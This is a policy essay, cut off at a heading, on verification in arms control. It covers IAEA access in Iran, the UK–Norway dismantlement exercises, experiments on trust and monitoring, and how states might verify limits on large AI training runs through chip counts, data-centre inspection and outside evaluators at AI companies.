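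On 17 June, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that would have had Iran dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which prints a Persian version of the agency's November report. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against.

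By November inspectors could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Satellite pictures had shown vehicles moving around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they could not show what was inside. For lack of evidence, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons, but it did not accuse Iran of doing so.

Iran has given several reasons for refusing. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them under attack. He reasonably pointed out that the IAEA had stopped work first, but his claim that Iran had not suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave a different account in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران*, saying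 that Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until there was political progress, and that inspectors had found ways to work safely near the front line in Ukraine.

The pattern of access suggests that danger only partly explains why Iran restricts inspections. The IAEA has also asked to visit a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran that the 2025 strikes did not damage, and Iran has not let it in. Yet Iran admits inspectors to Bushehr, where one attack in 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, so Iran has little to hide there. Iran may be protecting secrets, concealing uranium or holding back access as a bargaining chip, and any of these motives would lead it to open Bushehr first.

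On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he added that the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that this is the agency's motive, but an honest report would reveal that information. If inspectors found the uranium intact in a particular tunnel, they would verify Iran's stockpile but also show its enemies where to strike.

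Managed access offers little help with this problem. The scanner at Votkinsk worked because inspectors could learn what they needed to know without learning what the Soviet Union wanted to hide. At Isfahan, the IAEA needs to establish the same fact that Iran has military reasons to hide. The agency could perhaps report only that the total was correct and keep the locations secret, but Iran would have to trust it to do so.

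Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in late November 2026. Lawmakers had introduced bills to leave it, and one lawmaker complained in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty had not protected the country from attack or its nuclear sites from repeated strikes. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that parliament would urgently pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty requires three months' notice. Withdrawal would end Iran's safeguards agreement, and with it the inspectors' right to visit Bushehr.

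## Inspection exercises, laboratory experiments and opinion surveys

The organisers of an inspection exercise know what the host is hiding, so they can check whether the inspectors missed anything, which nobody can do when a real inspection finds nothing. They can also question both teams afterwards, or change the rules and run the inspection again. But the players have little to lose, so exercises are better at showing how inspectors reach their judgements than whether a frightened government would let inspectors in.

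### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to study how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. No nuclear-armed state had worked on this with a non-nuclear one before. The inspectors could not simply watch the work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and letting a Norwegian see how a warhead was built could have put Britain in breach.

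Britain and Norway held their first exercises in 2008 and 2009 at a Norwegian nuclear site. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo describe them in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, written for VERTIC, a London research group that attended as an independent observer. The two sides swapped roles, with Norwegians playing "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle ten bombs, and British specialists playing inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

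At one point the British asked to measure the dummy bomb outside its container, to make sure they were measuring the bomb and not something else in the box. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The British admitted that they had also wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing. Even friendly inspectors with a dummy weapon had tried to learn more than they needed, which suggests that a host who fears exposure is not necessarily making excuses.

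In December 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom played their real roles in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), their paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, says the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The Norwegian inspectors had to get to know a building where warheads would arrive for dismantlement, and plan how to seal the containers and set up a radiation detector.

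The hosts would not hand over plans of the building, and described it so vaguely that the two teams misunderstood each other about its purpose. The Norwegians could not move around freely enough to work out how somebody might remove material unseen. The hosts also refused to discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal would be secure. The inspectors suspected that a host could trick the detector into giving a false reading. Fire and explosives rules cut their time inside and made it harder to talk to one another. They left with an incomplete picture and no suitable inspection plan.

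Nobody was cheating, and both governments wanted inspection to work. The inspectors still had doubts, because a restriction that protects a secret can look exactly like one that hides a violation. The transparency–security trade-off therefore arose even without hostility between the parties.

The two governments are more hopeful. They think improvised restrictions make ambiguity worse, because a host that has not decided in advance what visitors may see will be extremely cautious. They recommend agreeing on procedures and definitions before anyone arrives. They also suggest that a host could safely share some classified facts. For example, it might reveal part of a building's physical protection and then change its security arrangements to compensate. They conclude that foreigners can enter sensitive sites without compromising national security. But the building they used in 2010 had no part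 in Britain's dismantlement work, so the exercise did not put the most important secrets at risk.

These exercises are the nearest thing to a controlled trial of inspection between two states, but they fall well short of one. Between 2009 and 2010 the organisers changed the location, the roles, the task and the hosts' instructions, so the results can't show how much of the confusion came from the hosts' caution. American officials had used a stricter design in Field Test 34 in 1967, when they varied the inspectors' access, the size of the teams and whether the host tried to cheat. They recorded how many classified items the inspectors saw and how often they correctly judged whether a weapon was genuine. The British and Norwegians left out cheating, so their exercises can show what made inspectors feel confident but not whether that confidence was justified.

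### How an information barrier works

The inspectors in 2010 were also planning where to use an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reports only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway were developing one together. It is a battery-powered box connected to a radiation detector, and it checks whether an object contains the kind of plutonium used in weapons.

Weapons plutonium consists mostly of the isotope plutonium-239, with a little plutonium-240. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. The detector records these energies, and software in the box calculates the ratio of the two isotopes and compares it with a threshold both sides have agreed on. The box shows only "pass" or "fail". If the threshold were 10 to 1, warheads with ratios of 14 to 1 and 20 to 1 would both pass, and the inspectors would not learn the exact composition of either.

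Early prototypes detected only cobalt. In autumn 2012 the team tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and varied in isotopic ratio. The team modified the box to make it more accurate, tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, and used the results to estimate how often it would be wrong in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the box is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

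The host needs to know that the box is not secretly storing the measurements, while the inspectors need to know that it will not show "pass" for every object. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, lists trust in equipment supplied by another party among the main challenges of warhead verification. According to Cliff and colleagues, nuclear-armed states have tended to insist on making any equipment used on their warheads, so the inspectors would depend on a machine built by the government they were checking.

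Britain and Norway responded by designing the box jointly, from simple parts that anyone can buy. They wrote the software in two versions, one in an ordinary programming language and one in code much closer to the machine's instructions, to find out which was easier to check. The inspectors can also ask the host to swap parts before a measurement and then examine the ones removed. For example, the host might supply ten apparently identical circuit boards, from which the inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one board, there would be a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors used it and a 90 per cent chance that they found it, provided they could recognise the tampering. After the measurement, however, the inspectors may examine every part except the one that processed the data, which is the part they would most want to see.

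A "pass" from the box shows only that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. A host could have put spare plutonium inside and kept the warhead, so the inspectors have to track each weapon from the moment it enters the process, using seals, cameras and checks at every door.

False readings are also a problem, because the box keeps no data that could explain them. If it wrongly failed 5 per cent of genuine bombs, an honest host presenting ten would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure. Repeating the test would resolve random errors, but not errors caused by something in the bomb's design. The X-ray scanner used under the 1987 missile treaty at least produced an image that both sides could discuss.

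### Whether trust colours the evidence

After the exercise in 2010, the organisers wondered what inspectors mean by "high confidence". Researchers at King's College London designed a series of student exercises to find out. The first took place in 2013, and by April 2015 there had been six, with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, distinguished confidence in the evidence from trust in the other side's intentions. The students in their simulations attended lectures and received clear rules on access, which removed much of the uncertainty that had spoiled the 2010 visit. The researchers then controlled both the technical information given to the students and the human factors that might affect trust. They collected the students' reactions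 through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and comments during play. They call the simulations "tightly-controlled" but the data qualitative.

Across the Initiative's exercises, inspectors became more confident when they could isolate the weapon and keep track of it, when they understood the site's daily routine, and when the host tried to help. Vague or inconsistent information from the host made them less confident. Most of these reactions are sensible, but help from the host is weak evidence of honesty, because a cheat can be helpful too. Some of the players in 2008 and 2009 realised that a host might give way on small matters to distract them from larger ones. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake their trust in those people for confidence in the process.

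In *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018), Bowen and three co-authors argue that inspection always carries this risk. Complete verification is technically impossible, so inspectors always have to judge without certainty, and their view of the host's intentions can influence their judgement.

This could happen in two ways. First, it may be the reasonable effect of starting from different beliefs, as in the earlier example, where evidence four times as likely under cheating raised one analyst's suspicion from 10 to 31 per cent and another's from 50 to 80. Second, prior trust may also change how strong the evidence seems. If the trusting analyst explains a broken seal as an accident and treats it as only twice as likely under cheating, suspicion rises to 18 per cent. If the suspicious analyst treats it as eight times as likely, suspicion rises to 89 per cent. The gap between them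 is then 71 percentage points instead of 49, and further evidence may not close it if each keeps interpreting it in the same way.

The work at King's supports the general claim that perceptions of the host matter, but qualitative data can't show how much. Researchers could test this more precisely by giving many teams the same evidence and telling half of them that the host had an honest record and the other half that it had cheated before. Students may also rely on first impressions more than professional inspectors do.

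RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* mentions an exercise that Britain hosted in Suffolk in 2017 with experts from Norway, Sweden and the United States. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024), in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification*, built a turn-based game in which players can quickly try out strategies for the inspectors and the state. Mayhew and colleagues describe a three-day workshop at which 25 people from every regional group in the United Nations simulated negotiations on verifying warheads. The workshop comes closer to testing whether states would join an agreement, because negotiators have to weigh intrusion against confidence before any treaty exists. But participants can refuse the terms without losing anything, or accept them without exposing a real base.

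### Whether control crowds out trust

Economists have used experiments with money to study a related question, whether people behave worse when somebody checks or restricts them, an effect known as crowding out. The best-known experiment is in Falk and Kosfeld's *Distrust* (2004), published in its final form in 2006. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who got double that amount. The principal could first insist on a minimum. Most principals did not, and they earned more as a result. When the possible minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. When it was 10, they gave about 23 if left free and about 17 if not. Falk and Kosfeld think that most agents saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and responded by giving less.

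Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the two versions with low minimums four times, with 476 people. Agents again reacted badly to control, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits. In another experiment, with 228 people, everyone received the same fee whatever they chose, and the harm from control outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more when resentment costs them nothing. A government deciding whether to break an arms treaty has a lot to lose, so the experiments in which choices affected pay are probably the better guide.

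Even the original result is only a partial analogy for arms control. Control in this game reduced what agents gave beyond the minimum, but a state that keeps exactly to a treaty's limits has done everything the treaty requires. If inspection similarly discourages voluntary restraint, the effect should appear outside the treaty, for example when a state stops showing restraint with a weapon the treaty does not cover. The game also tested a minimum requirement set by one side, whereas treaty inspection is observation under rules that both sides negotiated. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) argues that control is more acceptable when it is not aimed at one particular person. If governments react the same way, this is another reason to expect challenge inspections to give more offence than routine ones.

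#### When a contract disappears

*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan on what happens to trust when a binding contract ends. One player could keep $8 or pass it to a partner, where it became $24. The partner could then split this equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some pairs had a binding contract for two rounds, after which the first player learned that the partner had rejected it. All the first players passed the money on under the contract, but only about 40 per cent did so once it was gone. Players who never had a contract trusted their partners about 86 per cent of the time at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round.

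Malhotra and Murnighan conclude that people under a contract attribute good behaviour to the contract, so they learn little about their partner. But the fall to 40 per cent may have happened because the players had just learned that their partner had turned down a promise to share the money, which was itself a reason for suspicion. A fairer test would have the experimenter withdraw the contract without involving the partner. That would resemble arms control inspections that end on a date set by the treaty, whereas the partner's refusal is closer to one side refusing to resume inspections.

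#### When monitoring needs trust

A more recent paper, *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025), examined trust and enforcement together in experimental markets in which seven employers offered wages to ten workers over 15 periods. The workers could always do less than they had promised. The researchers first made employers more or less trusting by showing them examples of either reliable or unreliable workers from earlier sessions. They also varied enforcement. In the weakest version, employers could break their wage promises and could not recognise workers they had met before. In a stronger one, wage promises were binding and employers could track what each worker had done.

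Stronger enforcement brought large gains when employers began with high trust, but little or no gain when they began with low trust. Trusting employers offered high wages, saw which workers responded with more effort and kept rewarding them. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they could not learn from workers' past behaviour who would have repaid a better offer.

This supports the view that verification works best where some trust already exists, and it explains how low trust can last even when monitoring is available. But Bartling and colleagues also found that an even stronger form of enforcement could replace trust, so verification might do the same if it were strong enough. In arms control it seldom is, because states limit what inspectors may see. The workers in the experiment had no comparable secrets to protect, so it leaves out the main reason why states resist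 monitoring.

All these experiments test individuals, who can feel insulted by a stranger's distrust and react immediately. Government decisions pass through ministries, intelligence agencies and often a parliament, and officials may regard inspection as a normal part of a treaty. But leaders can also take offence, and domestic rivals can accuse them of submitting to foreigners. The experiments show that monitoring can damage trust between people under some conditions, but they do not establish that it usually does so between states.

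### What the public wants from arms control

In democracies, the public can affect whether a government joins a treaty. For *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2023. Only 15 per cent said they knew what New START was about, and about half had never heard of it. After reading a short description, 94 per cent thought the treaty was important for American security. Eighty-six per cent supported talks with Russia on a new treaty, and 88 per cent supported talks with China.

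Among the few who opposed talks, the most common reason was that the other side would cheat. This was the main objection of 29 per cent of opponents in the Russian case and 39 per cent in the Chinese one, or only about 4 and 5 per cent of everyone surveyed. The percentages for opponents are based on small groups of roughly 140 and 120 people.

Such opinions may change in a real political fight. The Prague researchers also surveyed people in Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and had 5,002 respondents across the five countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024). In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), they added an experiment in the United States and Britain on how messages from experts and politicians affect support. They argue that people who know little about treaties rely on simple ideas, which makes their opinions easy to change.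 *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a separate experiment with 1,219 Americans, found that official criticism of the treaty banning nuclear weapons increased opposition to it, especially when the criticism was on security and institutional grounds. A warning that a treaty "cannot be verified" might have the same effect, however good the inspections are.

These studies did not vary the inspection terms while keeping the rest of a treaty the same, so they can't show whether inspectors make a treaty more popular. Other polls have the same weakness. In *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, eight in ten respondents favoured extending New START. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* reproduces a briefing from polling on the same question, which told respondents that each side carried out 18 inspections a year. Every respondent read about the inspections, so there was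 no comparison group. A better experiment would describe the same treaty to three groups and vary only the verification, with satellites alone, American inspectors in Russia, or inspectors in both countries. Support might well be highest when only Russia has to accept inspectors.

Officials' opinions matter more directly but are harder to study. Smetana and co-authors ran a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees, but it was about the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers could use a similar study to ask officials how much access they would give inspectors, although officials might be reluctant to reveal their government's real limits.

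In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of hypothetical AI regulations to 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents preferred international rules to national ones by about 3 percentage points, and safety to innovation by 12. The preference for international rules was stronger for military uses of AI. It appeared in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The proposals did not cover inspection, so the lack of a preference for international rules in the two leading AI powers may have nothing to do with foreign inspectors.

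## What the evidence implies for agreements on AI

As far as is publicly known, no binding international agreement limited AI development at the end of November 2026, and no government had admitted foreign inspectors to check such a limit. Researchers therefore can't compare states that joined such an agreement with states that stayed out. They have to rely on engineers' proposals, on how governments and companies responded when outsiders asked for access, and on comparisons with older weapons.

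Most proposals would monitor compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI systems. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of operations the chips perform. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they run can calculate this total without seeing the model.

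### A rule that states declare large training runs

Daley considers a possible agreement between the United States and China under which each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations. National law would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips, and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would not cap progress, but it would give each side early warning of what the other was building. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but still useful.

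Two studies describe how inspectors might check such a rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, draw on 18 expert interviews. They distinguish confirming that declared work is what the state says it is from ruling out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover many of the same methods but rely more on physical access. The table applies their methods to Daley's example.

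| Method | What it could detect | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres and their power supply | Little that a rival isn't already collecting | In use, but unreliable against hidden sites |
| Chip inventories | Missing or smuggled chips | A country's total computing capacity | Hand counts possible now; remote checks need more secure chips |
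| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips, and wiring suited to large training runs | Layout, bottlenecks and military users | Possible now if states grant access |
| Records from chips | Software and data that don't match the declaration | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Basic features common; not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps and power meters | Work that doesn't match the records | The pattern of work, and possibly the model itself | Needs development and testing |
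| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever the person knows | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

#### Finding the chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, and its buildings and power lines are easy to see in satellite images. But if a government spread the same chips over twenty sites, each would need only 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. Engineers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting there.

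In the simplest version, inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also report their own location by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place.

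A chip inventory reveals less than a visit, but the total is still sensitive. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and an accurate Chinese inventory would show Washington how well the restrictions were working. Supply may also become harder to track. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, inspectors would eventually have to count chips at Chinese factories too.

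#### Looking inside the data centre

An inspector who walks through a data centre can see how the chips are wired together without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to check that chips are wired in groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. A group wired this way could answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

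The method works because training moves far more data than answering questions does. Chips that jointly train a model with a trillion weights may have to exchange about 2 terabytes at every step. Over a link that carries 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take 23 days, though the same link could easily carry 10,000 words of text a second. Even if engineers compressed the exchange a thousandfold, each step would take 33 minutes, and a run needs many thousands of steps. The method leaves a gap for some newer forms of training, in which chips spend most of their time writing answers that the model later learns from. Those answers are small enough to pass through the link.

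Daley lists what a monitor might learn incidentally, including how quickly a state could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. An inspector could check limits on wiring without seeing any code, but could still learn all of this by being on site.

#### Accounting for the hours

An operator could instead log the work of every chip and show that too few hours are left over for a secret run. A site with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, which is more than enough for a run above the threshold if such a run takes 20 million. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of the log, 1.8 million chip-hours a month remain unexplained, and a secret run would take about eleven months. But ten such sites working together could complete one in little more than a month. A country with more chips therefore has to account for a larger share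 of their time to give the same assurance.

To confirm the log, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The records could come from the chips. Some chips already block unapproved software from starting and keep data encrypted while processing it. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but a government would have to trust whoever made the chip. A chip that reports on its user might also let someone else switch it off, so a country that accepted one could give a rival power over its computers as well as information about them. Baker and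 colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Network taps and power meters avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing chips. Devices examined by both sides would intercept the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use, to detect undeclared work. In a more ambitious design, a secure processor sits beside each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade all of the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress.

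#### Asking the staff

Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might report a secret run. If 200 people know about the run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A government could also lower the chance to 18 per cent without shrinking the project, by frightening all 200 people until each is ten times less likely to report it.

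This kind of fear has already become an issue at OpenAI, an American company. In October 2026, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. A treaty could protect staff who report violations, but they would have to trust their own government to honour it.

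The verification methods that are ready now tend to either detect too little or reveal too many secrets, while methods that could provide both strong evidence and secrecy still need development. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But states with secrets fear giving more access, so this substitute works only for governments that already want an agreement badly. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they assume substantial political will.

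### How far the older cases apply

Daley places data centres between missile silos and biological laboratories. Like silos, they are large, fixed and dependent on visible power supplies, but they also mix military and civilian work as laboratories do, since the same chips may serve commercial customers, scientists and an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe put high-performance computers in their "dead zone", based on a quick rating. The largest training runs are easier to recognise than computing in general because they occupy thousands of chips for months, so a rule limited to those runs has better prospects than a rule on all AI.

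American and Soviet officers could watch the last SS-20 missile being destroyed, but after a violation of an AI agreement, nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model. Because models can be copied, a leak during inspection is also more serious. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, while someone who glimpsed the inside of a Soviet missile would still have had to build one.

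Inspectors would therefore have to discover a secret training run before it ended. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access, which would take up more than a quarter of a 90-day run. Daley wants a continuous supply of records during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. He also thinks the parties should agree beforehand on penalties, such as closer inspection or losing access to the other side's market.

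Better algorithms create a problem that hardly arose with missile treaties. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, so its developer could stay well below the original threshold and declare nothing. The parties could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor runs a ninth of the size at many more companies and universities. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by using more computing power for each answer. Daley therefore treats compute as a useful warning sign for the near term, not as a permanent measure of ability.

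#### When the leader has no reason to join

Cold War treaties depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction. Daley notes that AI may offer no such basis for restraint. If a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent advantage, it would have no reason to give its rival early warning that would help the rival respond.

A leading state might expect to gain 2 from fewer surprises, lose 1 from the intrusion, and lose another 10 if its lead would otherwise have proved decisive. It would then join only if it put the chance of a decisive lead below 10 per cent. American officials talk as if they think the chance is high. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump as saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay there.

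Better inspection would not remove this obstacle, because the leader wants to hide what the agreement requires it to declare. The IAEA faces a similar difficulty with the uranium at Isfahan. The leader's refusal would look like fear of inspection even if inspectors could learn nothing beyond what it had to declare.

A crisis might change what governments want. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near-disaster, could bring rivals together as quickly as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. This is plausible, but the first test-ban treaty after that crisis covered only the tests each side could detect without inspectors.

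### Whether monitors can separate the signal from the secret

Daley expects AI to speed up the vicious circle he describes, in which fear of spying and demands for more access feed each other. Analysts could combine a harmless-looking record of how busy a company's chips are each day with power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out how often the company trains new models and when the next one might appear. The watched state also has to consider what a better AI system could infer from the same records years later, so it restricts what it hands over. Better analysis may make up for some of the missing data, but it also gives the watched state more to fear, so a stronger monitoring system could make agreement harder.

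How far the demands escalate depends on how strongly each one provokes the next, which Daley doesn't estimate. If each demand led to another half as large, they would total only twice the first and the negotiators could settle, but if each led to another of the same size, they never would. The process can also reverse, as it did in the test-ban talks when better seismology lowered American demands.

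Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the watched state should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, without relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore the rest. He cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure, in which researchers measured and reduced the information that leaked during six narrowly defined verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that these experiments don't show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile government.

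Daley also proposes that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists from both sides test possible verification systems before their governments take fixed positions. The seismologists who did the preparatory work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty worked in much this way, but they took two decades. He thinks AI would need short cycles of testing that the participants could revise as they went.

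#### The case for optimism

Engineers who work on verification argue that digital evidence is easier to separate from secrets than physical evidence. An inspector at a missile base can't avoid seeing the buildings, but a computer can check a file and report only whether it passed, without revealing its contents.

One way to do this uses a digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the number, but the number will no longer match if anyone alters the file. An AI company could hand over a fingerprint of its training log every day. Months later, inspectors could pick some entries at random and have a sealed computer check them against the fingerprints and re-run the work. The computer would act as an information barrier, showing inspectors only "pass" or "fail". A method called a zero-knowledge proof goes further, letting a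 company prove mathematically that its total stayed below a limit without showing anyone the log. For large programs, such proofs still require far more computing than the work itself.

If such methods worked, they would make the trade-off between transparency and security mild, which Coe and Vaynman's model requires for a deal with inspections. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, and they argue that several largely independent methods would compensate for one another's failures. For example, six independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance.

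But some violations would defeat several methods at once. If a government kept some chips out of the inventory, those chips would carry no taps or meters and send in no records. Only spies, interviews and whistleblowers would be left, with a combined 66 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Cryptography can prove what a company did with the chips it declared, but it cannot reveal undeclared ones. The optimists have a good answer to the fear of exposure at declared sites, though nobody has yet tested most of it against a capable opponent. Their methods for finding hidden chips still depend on counting, spying and informants.

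### What outsiders could see in 2026

Several governments and companies made promises about AI in the autumn of 2026, but few of these promises provided for outside inspection. The table shows the status of each promise at the end of November.

| Promise | Access for outsiders | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators, September | Offices, company computers and many internal systems | Evaluators at work since October |
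| OpenAI's similar pledge, September | Agreed subjects, materials and staff contacts | Four pilot projects announced on 16 November |
| White House accord, September | None by itself; companies arrange their own evaluations | Voluntary |
| US–Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel, September | None | Leaders discussed AI on 19 November; unclear whether the planned exchange of officials took place |
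| Understanding on human control of military AI, November | None | Not in any written statement |

#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. On 29 September both companies joined others in signing the White House accord, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

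Anthropic moved first, in October, when it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

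The hardest issue in the negotiations was what reviewers could publish, not whether they would get access. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The information most useful for judging a model's risks is often what a competitor would most like to have. The companies therefore face a trade-off between transparency and security similar to the one states face, although they have chosen their inspectors and have no reason to see them as enemies.

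A separate review shows what such an arrangement can achieve. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic invited METR to study how far AI was speeding up its research, and let it interview staff and see test results for unreleased models. METR concluded that development was going about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster and so increased the risks METR was worried about.

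Much like the outside body in Coe and Vaynman's account, METR reported its conclusion to the public without revealing the secrets behind it. It could also say where redactions had affected its report. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. American readers may trust an independent group in California to make that judgement, but a Chinese government deciding whether to hold back its own companies probably would not.

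#### Narrower access at OpenAI

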